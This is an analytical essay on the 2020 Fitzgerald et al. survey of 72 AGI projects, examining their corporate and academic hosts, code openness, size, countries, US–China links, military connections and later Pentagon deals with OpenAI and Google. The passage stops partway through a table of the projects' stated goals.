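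Individual entries give evidence both for and against the idea that profitable work also advances AGI research. Vicarious, a San Francisco company working on robots, expected "plenty of value created in the interim" before it reached AGI, according to its co-founder Scott Phoenix. Cycorp, the Texas company behind Cyc, a large store of common-sense knowledge, did consulting for companies and governments. AGi3, a Los Angeles company, sold a conversational assistant called Aigo. But WILLIAM, a Ukrainian nonprofit project, argued that chasing short-term profits gets in the way of long-term work on AGI. NNAISENSE, a Swiss company, reportedly chose its contracts for what its machines would learn from them rather than for the fee, which suggests that the best-paid work was not always the best research.

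OpenAI's new company is also a poor example of synergy, since its purpose was to raise money. Investors fund research they expect to be profitable one day, even if it doesn't pay for itself now. On this evidence, the general growth of interest in AI is a simpler explanation for the net rise of about seven companies, which is too small to need a special one. Fitzgerald and colleagues come close to this view in their conclusion, reporting hints of synergy but nothing like the massive synergies found for certain other types of AI.

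The fall in academic projects is harder to explain by a general boom, they point out, because a boom should have increased the number of university projects too. Companies may have hired the academics away, which would fit either explanation, but only two people are known to have left for industry, which is little evidence.

### Open code

In his 2017 summary, Baum wrote that most projects published open-source code. That was true of the projects he had found, but not of the larger set found when the search widened. A project counts as open if it lets anyone download at least some source code related to its AGI work, as "restricted" if it supplies some only on request, and as "no" if it does neither.

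| Code available | Original 2017 set | Revised 2017 set | 2020 set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open | 25 | 32 | 33 |
| Restricted | 3 | 3 | 5 |
| No | 17 | 35 | 34 |

Over the three years almost nothing changed, from 32 open projects to 33. Fitzgerald and colleagues infer that the debate among AI researchers about when to publish their work had not yet had much effect on AGI projects. The larger difference lies between kinds of host. In 2020:

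| Type of institution | Projects | Open | Restricted | No |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private corporation | 39 | 14 | 1 | 24 |
| Academic | 15 | 11 | 2 | 2 |
| Public corporation | 6 | 2 | 0 | 4 |
| Nonprofit | 6 | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| Government | 3 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| None | 7 | 5 | 1 | 1 |

Universities shared code far more often than companies did, but the gap was smaller for companies on Baum's 2017 list. Among the private corporations in the 2020 set, seven of the ten from that list had some open code, compared with only seven of the 29 new ones. Fitzgerald and colleagues suggest that the new companies kept their code private for commercial reasons, and that this could mean a more competitive and less cooperative field. Some of them may instead have had little code to release. A start-up like Astrum would be recorded as "no" whether it was keeping its code private or had none.

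The "open" category is also broad, because releasing any AGI-related code qualifies a project. Intelligent Artifacts, an American company, counts as open although its AGI platform requires an account. DeepMind and OpenAI also count as open, although an outsider could not necessarily have rebuilt their systems from what they released. Baidu, Tencent and Uber all published software, but the researchers judged it unrelated to AGI and marked their laboratories "no". Other researchers might have classified that software differently.

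The figures give only limited evidence on the dispute between Goertzel, who wanted AGI developed in the open, and Bostrom, who thought that shared code would tighten a race. Nearly half the projects shared at least some of their work, so the openness Goertzel preferred was common. Bostrom's worry depends on whether rivals could catch up by using the shared code, which can't be judged without knowing how good the code was. Projects also had mixed motives for sharing. Cyc released an open version from 2001 to 2017, then began to require a licence, and used access to attract customers. Big Mother, a British nonprofit, limited access to its members in the hope of building a cooperative community.

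### How big the projects were

Size is the attribute that does most to change how the other counts look. The researchers used five bands, based mainly on the number of full-time staff:

| Band | Approximate full-time staff | Original 2017 set | Revised 2017 set | 2020 set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 5 or fewer | 13 | 28 | 30 |
| Small-medium | 5 to 15 | 12 | 21 | 23 |
| Medium | 15 to 30 | 14 | 15 | 13 |
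| Medium-large | 30 to 50 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Large | 50 or more | 4 | 4 | 4 |

Besides staff numbers, a project's size rating could be raised or lowered by its part-time workers, outside collaborators, publications, funding and progress on AGI. Where a project didn't list its people, the researchers looked for them on LinkedIn. Where an organisation also did other work, they tried to judge only the AGI part. For this reason, Microsoft's AI research group is rated medium-large, although it brought together more than 100 researchers.

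The four large projects in 2020 were DeepMind, OpenAI, Blue Brain and the Human Brain Project. The last two simulate brains, and they share a founder, a research strategy and a lead institution, which is a Swiss university. The European Commission committed about a billion dollars over ten years to the Human Brain Project, but the money also paid for medical data systems and basic neuroscience. The researchers don't explain in the project's entry how they separated the AGI part from the rest. In 2017 Baum had named only three projects as the largest. Blue Brain became the fourth because of the new size bands, not because it had grown.

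Some of the smallest projects were one person's hobby and took less time than a full-time job. The largest had over 100 times as many people.

Of the 39 projects the wider search added to the list, 25 were small, 12 were small-medium, two were medium and none was larger. One of the medium projects, Sanctuary AI in Canada, only started in 2018, so in 2017 Baum had missed just one project of medium size or larger, a company called Graphen. This suggests the list is reliable for bigger projects, at least those that openly said they were pursuing AGI.

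The number of companies rose much more than the amount of work. For a rough estimate, suppose that each small project had two or three people, each project in the middle bands had the midpoint of its band, and each large project had 100. The 72 projects would then employ nearly 1,100 people. The 39 new projects make up over half the list but would employ about a fifth of the people. The four large projects would employ over a third, and more if any had more than 100 staff.

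The same correction changes the comparison between companies and universities. Of the 39 projects at private corporations, 18 were small, compared with three of the 15 academic projects. Two of the academic projects were large. The typical university project was therefore somewhat bigger than the typical project at a private company.

### What 72 projects can say about a race

In the racing model, each team's capability is equally likely to fall anywhere between zero and a maximum. Fitzgerald and colleagues note this assumption and suggest checking it against the actual distribution of project sizes, which it fits badly. If 72 projects were spread evenly between no staff and 100, about 36 would have more than 50 people and three or four would have five or fewer. The researchers found four large projects and 30 small ones.

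The risk of disaster in the model depends heavily on which projects one counts as racing. Counting all of them gives 72 teams, and counting only the large ones gives four. Leaving out the brain simulations as well, on the view that projects to build a digital mouse brain are not racing DeepMind, gives two. Suppose that no team knows any team's capability, including its own, that the maximum capability is 1, and that every team is fully hostile to the others. The risk is then nearly 99 per cent with 72 teams, 75 per cent with four and 50 per cent with two. At a quarter of that hostility, four teams would take full precautions and run no risk, but 72 would still face a risk of 94 per cent.

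That version of the model is also doubtful here because it assumes that teams don't know even their own capability, and a person working alone on a GitHub project surely knew that he was behind DeepMind. The version in which everyone knows everyone's capability fits better. In that version, the number of teams doesn't matter, only the leader's enmity and its lead over the second team. The survey doesn't show that lead, because its top size band has no upper limit. DeepMind and OpenAI are both "large", even if one was several times the size of the other.

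The smaller projects could still matter, though, for two reasons. First, the size code describes a project's team, not its owner's resources. Tencent's laboratory is coded small-medium, like many start-ups, but Tencent could have expanded it quickly. Baum made this point in 2017 about several of the Chinese projects. Second, capability may depend on having the right idea, and Fitzgerald and colleagues allow that a small, poorly funded group could get lucky. If so, each small project has some chance of building AGI, but nobody knows how much. The total of 72 projects is therefore a weak guide to the danger and could overstate or understate it.

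Many of the teams also had links to each other, although the model assumes they had none. DeepMind and OpenAI worked together on safety research, and Microsoft had invested in OpenAI while running its own research group. Fitzgerald and colleagues take such links as a sign of a community that partly works towards common goals. That may be too hopeful, since firms can cooperate on safety research and still compete hard for customers and staff, but the links are a reason to doubt that hostility between teams was near its maximum. The projects new to the 2020 list tended to have fewer links.

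### The policy advice

Fitzgerald and colleagues mainly recommend attention to corporate governance, because of the number of companies, and to research policy, because of the number of universities. Corporate governance means the rules and pressures that shape how a company makes decisions. Some come from inside the company, such as campaigns by employees, and others from outside, such as government regulation and financial incentives. On research policy, they point in particular to the review boards that Yampolskiy and Fox proposed. Baum gave those boards an important role in 2017. By 2020 the researchers thought the role was smaller but still significant, and likely to shrink further if academic projects kept disappearing.

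Fitzgerald and colleagues also write that the growth in corporate projects since the 2017 survey heightens the concern that companies will put profit ahead of safety. The concern is fair, but most of the companies behind that growth were already there in 2017. The increase is therefore mainly evidence that the danger was greater in 2017 than it looked, and only slight evidence that it had grown since.

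Corporate governance measures also depend on company size. An employee campaign can do little in a very small company, and 18 of the 39 private corporations had about five people or fewer. In practice the advice applies to a handful of organisations, among them OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Facebook and Vicarious. The researchers suggest that policy might concentrate on the larger projects. They say that, besides their chance of success, these projects matter because they attract scarce researchers and can lobby governments.

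Some companies had begun to experiment with their corporate structure. OpenAI's company capped its profits and belonged to the nonprofit, and Mauhn, a small Belgian company, also capped its profits. Vicarious had registered as a flexible purpose corporation, reportedly so that it could pursue social benefit instead of profit. The survey has no category for such structures, so its figures can't show whether they were becoming more common or made any difference. The researchers say that a fuller description of AGI companies would help governance efforts.

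Review boards, however, probably deserve more weight than the falling number of academic projects suggests. The 15 academic projects included two of the four largest on the list, and universities have staff and procedures that a board could use. Neither kind of policy would reach the seven projects that had no institution. All seven were small, and five had put their code online, where anyone could use it.

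## Which countries the projects were in

In 2020, the leaders of AGI projects worked in 23 countries, and 37 countries had some part in a project. The figure of 23 is fairly reliable, but the figure of 37 depends heavily on what counts as taking part.

### Lead countries and partner countries

Fitzgerald and colleagues assigned each project one lead country, where its administrative or operational leadership was based. They counted any other country with a secondary site or partner institution as a partner country, so a project could have several partner countries or none.

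A project's lead country is where its managers are, not its owners. Google owns DeepMind, but DeepMind's lead country is the United Kingdom because it is run from London. When a project's people are scattered across countries, small clues determine its lead country. OpenCog is highly international, and its lead country is the United States because its website mentioned an application for American nonprofit status.

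Compared with Baum in 2017, the researchers in 2020 gave more weight to formal information, such as a project's website, and less to where team members lived. They were also somewhat stricter about partner countries, and generally counted a joint paper only if it was central to the project.

The surveys didn't assign partner countries consistently. They list the United States as a partner country for NNAISENSE, the Swiss company, because one of its founders lives in Austin, Texas. Big Mother, the British nonprofit, lists volunteers in six other countries but has no partner countries. OpenAI has none either, although its entry names DeepMind as a partner institution.

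The United States led 32 projects, China five and the United Kingdom four. Australia, Canada, Russia and Switzerland led three each, and India led two. Fifteen countries led one each: Austria, Belgium, Brazil, the Czech Republic, Finland, France, Iceland, Iran, Ireland, Japan, the Netherlands, Pakistan, Sweden, Turkey and Ukraine. Two small open-source projects, MARAGI and NDEYSS, gave no location.

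Eight of those fifteen countries led only one project, and it was in the smallest size band. Iran's was AGI Brain, Mohammadreza Alidoust's project in Mashhad, which showed activity only in 2018 and 2019. Brazil's was Drayker, which seemed to have one public team member.

Within the United States, 13 projects were in California, four in New York and three in Pennsylvania. Ten other states and Washington, D.C. had one each, and OpenCog had no identifiable home state. Fitzgerald and colleagues attribute this spread largely to universities, which are scattered across the country, while AI companies cluster in a few cities. Their entries only partly support that explanation. The eight university-based American projects were in five states, and only Pennsylvania, Michigan and Tennessee would have no projects without them. Companies and individuals account for the rest of the spread.

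The researchers also report slightly fewer US-based projects in 2020 than in 2017. Six of the 13 projects that stopped in that period were American, and five of those six were at universities, so the fall is probably part of the decline in academic projects.

### How firm the figure of 37 is

The 45 projects in Baum's original 2017 survey had leaders in 14 countries and some presence in 30. A wider search later raised the 2017 figures by six each, to 20 and 36. Actual change over the next three years added three countries with project leaders and only one country overall, bringing the 2020 figures to 23 and 37.

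Fourteen of the 37 countries led no projects and are listed only as partners. The Human Brain Project has 18 partner countries, six of which (Denmark, Greece, Hungary, Portugal, Slovenia and Spain) appear nowhere else in the survey. Without this project, which a stricter definition of AGI might exclude, the total would be 31 countries.

Italy and Norway would then be counted only because of Nigel, a personal assistant made by Kimera, a small company in Oregon. The 2017 survey listed no partner countries for Nigel, but the 2020 survey listed six, citing the company's "about us" page. Excluding Nigel too would reduce the total to 29.

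The survey gives no partner countries for ACT-R, Carnegie Mellon's model of human thinking, although the project's website lists 110 collaborating institutions in 19 countries. Some of the people listed had moved on to other work, and the researchers couldn't confirm that any of the partnerships was still active. The survey also dropped four partner countries for Blue Brain because a web page listing its partners had gone offline, though Fitzgerald and colleagues allow that the partnerships may have continued.

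The survey acknowledges that counting looser collaborations would add Mexico, Morocco, Sri Lanka, Venezuela and Zimbabwe, among others. Counting Big Mother's volunteers would also add Poland and the United Arab Emirates, for a total of at least 44 countries. The total could therefore be anywhere from about 29 to 44, depending on the counting rule.

### Where there were few projects

Ethiopia, a partner country of OpenCog, was the only African country involved. In Latin America, Brazil had the project Drayker and was a partner country of SingularityNET. Pakistan had one project, NiHa, at a university institute. India was the lead country for two projects and a partner country for two more.

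The researchers count three projects in the Middle East, excluding Israel: AGI Brain in Iran, Omega in Turkey, and the Human Brain Project through its Turkish partner. The count rises to five with Israel, which was a partner on Facebook's CommAI project, Soar and the Human Brain Project. Israel and Germany were each partners on three projects but led none, which the researchers find interesting because both countries are important centres of technology.

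Some of these gaps may come from searching only in English. Fitzgerald and colleagues suggest three responses to the gaps that are real: spreading AGI research more widely, giving the missing regions a larger voice in global AGI governance, and concentrating policy on the countries that have projects. The last two are compatible, since a government can regulate the laboratories on its territory while other countries help decide the rules. The case for a wider voice doesn't depend much on the survey, because an AGI catastrophe could harm people in countries with no projects.

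### The United States and its allies

Baum wrote in 2017 that almost all projects, including all the larger ones, were in the United States or an allied country, and that this "could simplify policymaking". Fitzgerald and colleagues made the same argument in their 2020 survey. Allied governments already cooperate on defence and trade, so they should find it easier than rivals would to agree on rules for AGI. If most projects are in those countries, fewer would fall outside the rules.

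The surveys don't define "ally", and the answer depends on the definition. The table below counts NATO's 2020 members, Australia and Japan as allies. The last column estimates each group's share of all project staff, using the same rough assumptions that gave a total of nearly 1,100 people.

| Lead country | Projects | Large projects | Share of staff (rough) |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 32 | 1 | 45% |
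| Allies (ten countries) | 17 | 1 | 24% |
| Austria, Finland, Ireland, Sweden, Switzerland | 7 | 2 | 22% |
| China | 5 | 0 | 4% |
| Russia | 3 | 0 | 1% |
| Brazil, India, Iran, Pakistan, Ukraine | 6 | 0 | 2% |
| Not identified | 2 | 0 | Under 1% |

On this definition, the United States and its allies led 49 of the 72 projects, or 68 per cent. Adding the five European countries outside NATO brings the share to 78 per cent of projects and about nine-tenths of the staff. (Finland and Sweden have since joined NATO.)

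Whether Switzerland counts as a US ally matters most, because it hosted two of the four large projects, Blue Brain and the Human Brain Project. Switzerland is neutral and belongs to neither NATO nor the European Union. Baum's statement that "all of the larger projects" are in the United States and its allies is true only if Switzerland counts as an ally. The 2020 paper's conclusion is inconsistent on this point. It places "most of the larger projects" in the United States and its allies, then suggests that policy there could have jurisdiction over "all of the larger ones".

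The argument doesn't depend on calling the countries allies, though. All six projects rated medium-large or large were led from the United States, the United Kingdom or Switzerland. An agreement among three governments on good terms would have been much easier to reach than one among 23, and it would have covered the projects that probably mattered most.

The United States was the lead or a partner country for 41 of the 72 projects, including OpenAI and DeepMind, so American law alone would have reached more than half of them. This gives some support to Scherer's preference for starting with federal rules. But 29 projects had a known location and no recorded American presence, including the two large Swiss ones, so federal rules would have left many projects to other governments.

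In his summary of the 2017 survey, Baum found projects entirely outside the United States and its allies only in China and Russia. The 2020 list is more varied. It includes eleven projects with no recorded presence in the United States, an allied country or the five other European countries in the table, and a purely Western agreement might have missed them. Three were in China, three in Russia, and one each in Brazil, India, Iran, Pakistan and Ukraine. Eight were small, and the largest, a brain-inspired AI centre at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, was medium-sized. The Indian project, the robotics company Olbrain, had incorporated in Delaware.

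The concentration was real, and it looks stronger when measured by staff than by projects. It is less certain that it makes policy easier. The survey shows where people worked when almost nobody was restricting AGI research, and Wilson argued for a treaty because restrictions would make the work move. Open-source code is another problem, as both surveys acknowledge, because people in any country could build on it. Fitzgerald and colleagues didn't try to identify countries whose people contributed only in this way.

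The survey also does not measure whether the governments concerned wanted to regulate AGI or would have agreed on how. Allies can disagree about rules for an industry in which their companies compete.

### Six links between the United States and China

Shulman worried about states racing each other to AGI, and by 2020 the obvious pair was the United States and China. Fitzgerald and colleagues looked for signs of such a race. China led five projects and was a partner on four others, and the United States was involved in six of those nine. No other pair of countries had as many links; the United States had four each with the United Kingdom and Australia. The researchers found this fairly reassuring, taking the six links as "suggesting a relationship that is more cooperative than competitive".

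The project entries don't bear this out. Four of the six seem to be single companies with offices in both countries:

- **AIBrain** began in Seoul in 1997, expanded to Palo Alto in 2012 and opened in Shenzhen in 2017.
- **Baidu Research** had offices in Beijing, Shenzhen and Sunnyvale, California.
- **Graphen**, an American company, has China, Singapore and Taiwan as partner countries on the strength of its contact page.
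- **Tencent's AI laboratory** had an office in Seattle.

None of the four entries lists a partner institution. An office abroad may exist only to hire people or find customers. A Chinese company trying to outdo American laboratories would have good reason to open an office in Seattle and recruit their staff, and the survey would record the office as a link between the two countries.

The other two projects, OpenCog and SingularityNET, were both Goertzel's. OpenCog, like the four companies, has no partner institution. SingularityNET has several, including Hanson Robotics, a robot maker in Hong Kong, which may be why China is among its partner countries. The entry lists staff in each of the other five partner countries but none in China. SingularityNET's partnership with Hanson Robotics is the closest any of the six projects comes to separate American and Chinese institutions working together.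 Both of Goertzel's projects depended on his unusually international network.

Some links with other countries were more substantial. Soar, the cognitive architecture at the University of Michigan, listed the University of Portsmouth in England and Bar-Ilan University in Israel as partners. The survey found no such institutional cooperation between the United States and mainland China.

The offices are weak evidence against a race, though they gave each country's researchers some contact with the other's and gave the companies a commercial reason to want good relations. The small size of the Chinese projects is better evidence. None was large, and by the rough estimate above, all five together employed about 4 per cent of the staff of all the listed projects. If China was racing to build AGI in 2020, it was not putting its effort into these projects, although the survey's methods could have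 missed others.

Fitzgerald and colleagues describe China's four partner roles as "a decrease from 3 in 2017". The project entries confirm that there were four, so "decrease" is presumably a slip for "increase".

Baum's summary of the 2017 survey mentions six China-based projects, while the 2020 paper gives five for both years. The sixth was almost certainly SingularityNET, which the researchers no longer counted as led by China after they recoded the 2017 data. The other five in 2017 would have been Baidu, Tencent, the two projects at the Chinese Academy of Sciences and Real AI in Hong Kong. By 2020 He4o, the work of one programmer, had replaced Real AI, a small company, so the total stayed at five.

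### State-backed research and later relations

Three Chinese projects had no American link: He4o and two at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, a state institution. The Academy's projects were the China Brain Project and the medium-sized centre mentioned above. Both aimed to build more intelligent machines by learning from the brain, and both had a military link, described in the next section. They were the projects closest to the Chinese government, and neither had a recorded partner abroad. The American links were all in companies and in Goertzel's projects.

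A paper published a year later makes this more significant. In *China's "New Generation" AI-Brain Project* (2021), Hannas and Chang, analysts at Georgetown University, describe a state-backed plan to achieve breakthroughs in AI by modelling human thought, the kind of research the Academy was doing. They write that China's leaders were seeking a "first-mover advantage", a phrase that implies a race. This doesn't show that the Academy's projects were close to AGI, but it is more direct evidence of what the government wanted than the location of Baidu's offices.

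The United States and China have since both competed and cooperated on AI. In July 2025 the White House published its AI policy as *Winning the Race: America's AI Action Plan*. In September 2026, after a summit between Donald Trump and Xi Jinping, the United States announced a channel for AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" with China, as Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*. Governments made both decisions, and no one could have predicted either from a count of company offices.

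## Military connections

Shulman worried that states would compete to build AGI for military dominance. If they were already doing so in 2020, some of the surveyed projects should have had military connections. Fitzgerald and colleagues found such connections for nine of the 72 projects, mostly through research funding for American universities. They concluded from the public record that no military was pursuing AGI for major strategic purposes.

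### What counted as a connection

The researchers searched project websites and the wider internet for military links. They also read the acknowledgements in recent papers, where academics usually thank their funders. They marked a project "yes" if it was based in a military organisation, received military money or worked with a military in some other way. Even a very small link counted, such as funding for basic research with no obvious military use, or a connection through work unrelated to AGI. Fitzgerald and colleagues chose this broad rule because so few projects had any military link that a narrower rule would have left little to study.

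A "no" required the project to state that it did not collaborate with militaries. Every other project was "unspecified". In 2017 Baum had also given a "no" when he could examine all of a project's work and found no link. The 2020 researchers dropped that option because checking a whole project was too difficult, so two Swedish projects, Animats and Alice in Wonderland, went from "no" to "unspecified".

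| Military connection | Original 2017 set | Revised 2017 set | 2020 set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | 10 | 10 | 9 |
| No | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Unspecified | 33 | 58 | 61 |
| All projects | 45 | 70 | 72 |

The two projects rated "no" in 2020 were AERA and the Human Brain Project, and neither fits the rule perfectly. AERA's rating is based on the ethics policy of its partner, the Icelandic Institute for Intelligent Machines, in which the project's leader, Kristinn Thórisson, criticises military AI. The Human Brain Project's rating is based mainly on its funding, which came from a European Union programme that allowed only civil research. That condition restricted what the project could do with the money, but it is weaker evidence about the other work of the project's 140 partner institutions.

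### The six university projects

Six of the nine projects with a "yes" were at American universities. The evidence for them varies a good deal in age and strength.

**ACT-R**, Carnegie Mellon's theory of human thinking, received funding from the US Office of Naval Research, according to a 2016 paper by Zhang and colleagues. The ACT-R website lists five American military institutions among its 110 collaborators, including the Army Research Laboratory and the US Military Academy. However, the survey researchers declined to use this list as evidence of partner countries.

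The homepage for CLARION, Ron Sun's model of the mind at Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute, credits the Office of Naval Research and the Army Research Institute without giving dates. Reported funding for Leabra, Randall O'Reilly's brain model, came from the Office of Naval Research and the Army Research Laboratory.

**Sigma**, led by Paul Rosenbloom at the University of Southern California, has the most recent dated evidence of a military connection among the six projects. Rosenbloom and Ustun reported army funding in a 2019 paper, and Rosenbloom reported air force and navy funding in 2013.

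LIDA, Stan Franklin's project at the University of Memphis, was counted as having a military connection because of an older system called IDA, which the US Navy had paid for and used for "job distribution". The "D" in both names originally stood for "distribution", but Franklin's group has since changed it to "decision" in LIDA.

Soar's spin-off company, SoarTech, listed research laboratories of the US Army, Navy and Air Force among its clients, along with DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency. It also advertised military applications heavily on its website.

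The only two other American university projects on the 2020 list, NARS and ANSNA, came from the same research group at Temple University. So six of the eight American academic projects had a military link, compared with none of the seven academic projects elsewhere. The difference probably reflects how the United States pays for science more than any military plan for AGI, because military agencies such as the Office of Naval Research fund much basic research.

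### Cyc and the Chinese projects

**Cyc**, Cycorp's store of common-sense knowledge, is the only one of the nine projects based solely at a company. According to its entry, Cycorp received a $25 million contract to analyse terrorism for the US military. The sources are a page on the company's website and a 2005 conference paper by Deaton and colleagues about a terrorism database built with Cyc. The contract shows that a military bought a product from an AGI project, but the paper was 15 years old when the researchers cited it.

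The other two projects were at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, and both worked with China's Academy of Military Medical Sciences (AMMS). AMMS was a partner in the **China Brain Project**, according to a 2018 *Nature* article by Cyranoski. The partnership is fairly natural, since the project also aimed to reduce the burden of brain disorders. The **Research Center for Brain-Inspired Intelligence** qualified because its researchers wrote a 2018 paper with AMMS (Kong et al.).

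Of the nine, the centre has the weakest evidence, a single joint paper. The researchers say they applied their general policy of not counting joint papers to every attribute, and they found no official partners for the centre. Applying the policy here would have changed the centre's code to "unspecified" and reduced the total to eight.

The 2020 survey counted military links of any age, although it required partner institutions to have been active in the previous three years. Only Sigma and the two Chinese projects have evidence that clearly dates from 2018 to 2020. Soar probably had a current link too, since SoarTech was still advertising to military customers. The evidence for the other five is older or undated. Nine projects therefore had a military link at some point, but as few as four may have had a current one.

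### From ten projects to nine

Fitzgerald and colleagues report ten projects with military connections in 2017 but name only nine: ACT-R, CLARION, DSO-CA, Icarus, Leabra, LIDA, Sigma, SNePS and Soar. The tenth is almost certainly Cyc. Its entry records no change in its coding for military connections since 2017, and the researchers say only the two Chinese projects gained a connection after that year.

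Three of the ten dropped out because the projects had stopped. Two were the American university projects SNePS and Icarus, and Icarus had reported funding from the navy and DARPA. The third, DSO-CA, was the only one of the ten inside a military research organisation. Gee Wah Ng led it at DSO National Laboratories, Singapore's main defence research agency, where he worked on a model of how the human brain processes information. The project seems to have ended when he left for a technology agency under Singapore's home affairs ministry. He continued to publish on AGI, but the researchers found no sign that his new employer was building an AGI.

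The summary of the 2020 survey lists this fall from ten projects to nine among the changes in the field, although no continuing project gave up a military connection. The projects' locations changed more than their number. In 2017 nine were American and one was Singaporean, while in 2020 seven were American and two were Chinese.

The Chinese increase may be partly due to timing. The evidence of both projects' military links appeared in 2018, but research often begins before the year it is published. If both links already existed in 2017, the total fell from 12 that year to nine in 2020.

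### What "unspecified" leaves open

All nine projects with a military connection were among the 33 that stayed on Baum's list from 2017 to 2020. The researchers identified no such connection among the 39 new projects. Most of the new projects were small companies, so many of them probably had none. But the method is also more likely to find connections at universities, because academics name their funders in their papers, and a start-up that publishes no papers has no acknowledgements to search.

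On the codes alone, the true number of projects with military connections could be anywhere from nine to 70. Fitzgerald and colleagues think that many of the 61 unspecified projects had none, because they didn't work on military applications and weren't at the kind of institution that usually has military ties. This is convincing for a hobby project on GitHub. It is less convincing for several of the companies, whose entries mention possible links:

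- Google had extensive US defence contracts, which the researchers judged to be unrelated to DeepMind.
- Uber was working with the Army Research Laboratory on a flying taxi service, but its AI laboratory didn't seem to have military contracts.
- Intelligent Artifacts, a small American company, had a partnership with Sikorsky, which makes military helicopters.
- Brandon Rohrer began the Robot Brain Project while he was at Sandia National Laboratories, an American nuclear weapons laboratory.

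Leaving out Google's and Uber's contracts makes sense if a project is treated as separate from its owner. The treatment of old links is harder to follow. The Robot Brain Project stayed "unspecified" because its connection to Sandia appeared inactive, while LIDA got a "yes" because of a past project. A student at the US Air Force's technical university used HTM, Numenta's brain-inspired system, in a 2008 thesis on detecting unusual network activity. This wasn't counted either, even though the rule was meant to include any link, "however limited".

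A few doubtful cases could therefore move the total by several projects in either direction. They would not change the main conclusion much, since links such as a student thesis or a flying taxi don't amount to a military plan for AGI. The unspecified codes matter more for the largest projects. Of the four rated large, the Human Brain Project was a "no" and DeepMind, OpenAI and Blue Brain were unspecified, so the survey has no firm finding on the military ties of DeepMind and OpenAI, the two companies that mattered most. By the earlier rough staff estimates, the nine projects with known connections employed about 13 per cent of the people on the list.

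### Whether a strategic programme could have been missed

The researchers state their conclusion with varying strength. In the summary, they report that they identified no major strategic military work on AGI. They also say there that the absence of large government projects "suggests" that no government was aggressively pursuing AGI for strategic advantage. This second statement goes beyond what they found, because it assumes that such an effort would have left public traces.

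The search offers more reassurance if it was likely to find any programme that existed. Suppose someone put the chance of a secret strategic programme somewhere at 20 per cent before the search. If the search had a 10 per cent chance of detecting it, finding nothing should lower that estimate only to about 18 per cent, whereas an 80 per cent chance of detection should lower it to about 5 per cent. These figures are illustrative, but the lower detection rate seems more realistic for a classified programme. Fitzgerald and colleagues say that a military seeking dominance through AGI would probably keep its programme secret, and they treat secret programmes as beyond the scope of their work.

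The researchers could also have missed military AGI programmes that weren't secret. They searched in English, so they could have overlooked a programme described openly in Chinese or Russian. A military could also fund relevant research without calling it AGI. The researchers mention two DARPA programmes, µBRAIN and CREATE, on brain-like computing and autonomous systems, which might be early steps towards AGI although neither is labelled AGI. They also considered C-BRIC, a five-year American university centre that worked on brain-inspired computing for machines such as self-flying drones, with $27 million from an industry research body and further money from DARPA. They left it off the list because it was "not explicitly AGI".

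An army could also download the code of one of the 33 open-source projects and build on it in private, which would leave no recorded connection to that project.

The known military uses were modest, which also supports the conclusion. Fitzgerald and colleagues describe the work of Cyc and SoarTech as largely tactical, meaning it would improve what armed forces already did without changing the balance of power. They concede that tactical work might also be an early stage of something more ambitious, but the entries give no sign that it was.

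They find further support in the projects' stated goals. Eight of the nine said they were building AGI for the sake of knowledge, Cyc said it wanted to benefit people, and none said it sought military advantage. The researchers infer that the projects and their universities set these goals, not the militaries. That is probably right, but the stated goals are weak evidence of what the funders wanted. The navy could pay for a professor's work because it hopes to use the results, even if the professor is simply curious about the mind.

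The survey is good evidence that the listed projects had modest military links, but weak evidence that no military had a serious AGI programme elsewhere. It also covers only one point in time. The researchers suggested that governments might mainly regulate private AGI work rather than drive it. Governments could also become customers, as the United States soon did.

### OpenAI and Google since 2020

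In the 2020 survey, OpenAI's entry contained no evidence for or against military work. DeepMind's entry mentioned that its researchers had pledged in 2018 not to work on lethal autonomous weapons. Google had also published principles in 2018 ruling out AI for weapons, after employees protested against its work on a Pentagon programme for analysing drone footage.

OpenAI changed its rules first, removing a ban on "military and warfare" uses from its usage policies in January 2024, as The Intercept reported at the time. It kept a ban on using its services to develop weapons. That December it announced a partnership with Anduril, an American defence company, to improve systems that defend against drones. In June 2025 the US Department of Defense announced a contract worth up to $200 million for OpenAI to prototype advanced AI for both "warfighting" and administrative work. OpenAI's announcement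 gave examples further from combat, such as health care for service members and defence against cyberattacks.

Google dropped its promise not to build AI for weapons or surveillance in February 2025. Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, and another executive explained the change on the company's blog, arguing that democracies should lead in developing AI. In July 2025 the Pentagon announced a contract with Google worth up to $200 million and made similar awards to two newer developers, Anthropic and xAI. In December the Pentagon launched GenAI.mil, a service for its staff that began with a version of Google DeepMind's Gemini.

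In February 2026 OpenAI announced an agreement to run its models on the Pentagon's classified networks. The company said the agreement set limits on domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons.

Under the 2020 rule, OpenAI would now clearly be a "yes". DeepMind would be one too, unless a researcher attributed the sale of its models to Google alone. That distinction would be harder to defend than in 2020, because the Pentagon now uses DeepMind's main product.

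These deals came years after the 2020 survey, so they don't show that its conclusion was wrong at the time. The Pentagon was buying general-purpose systems that companies had developed mainly for other customers, so the deals also don't show that it was running an AGI programme of its own. However, the systems came from the two developers that had been the largest AI companies on the list, and $200 million is eight times the value of Cyc's terrorism contract. For most of the nine projects of 2020, the military had funded research by small university groups. By 2026 it was using the leading laboratories' products, partly on classified networks, where a survey of public sources could record the agreement but not how the products were used.

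## Stated goals and engagement on safety

Fitzgerald and colleagues also coded what each project said about its goals and safety. They call the coding of goals "especially interpretative", and the safety codes need at least as much judgement. Both surveys conclude that academic projects did less about safety than companies did, but a recount of the 2020 entries doesn't support this.

### Six kinds of goal

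A project's stated goal could be what it wanted to achieve by building AGI or what it planned to have the AGI itself pursue. Big Mother, the British nonprofit, planned a machine whose main objective would be to satisfy human preferences. The ACT-R researchers at Carnegie Mellon wanted to understand human thinking and described no objective for a future machine. Fitzgerald and colleagues sort both kinds of statement into the same six categories, and use "unspecified" for projects whose goals they couldn't identify.

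| Goal | What the project wants | Original 2017 set | Revised 2017 set | 2020 set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanitarian | To benefit humanity as a whole, for example by ending poverty or disease | 19 | 33 | 38 |
| Intellectualist | To build AGI as an intellectual achievement, or to gain knowledge with it | 23 | 28 | 26 |
| Transhumanist | To benefit advanced biological or mechanical beings, perhaps including the AGI | 2 | 3 | 5 |
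| Profit | To make money for the builders | 1 | 4 | 3 |
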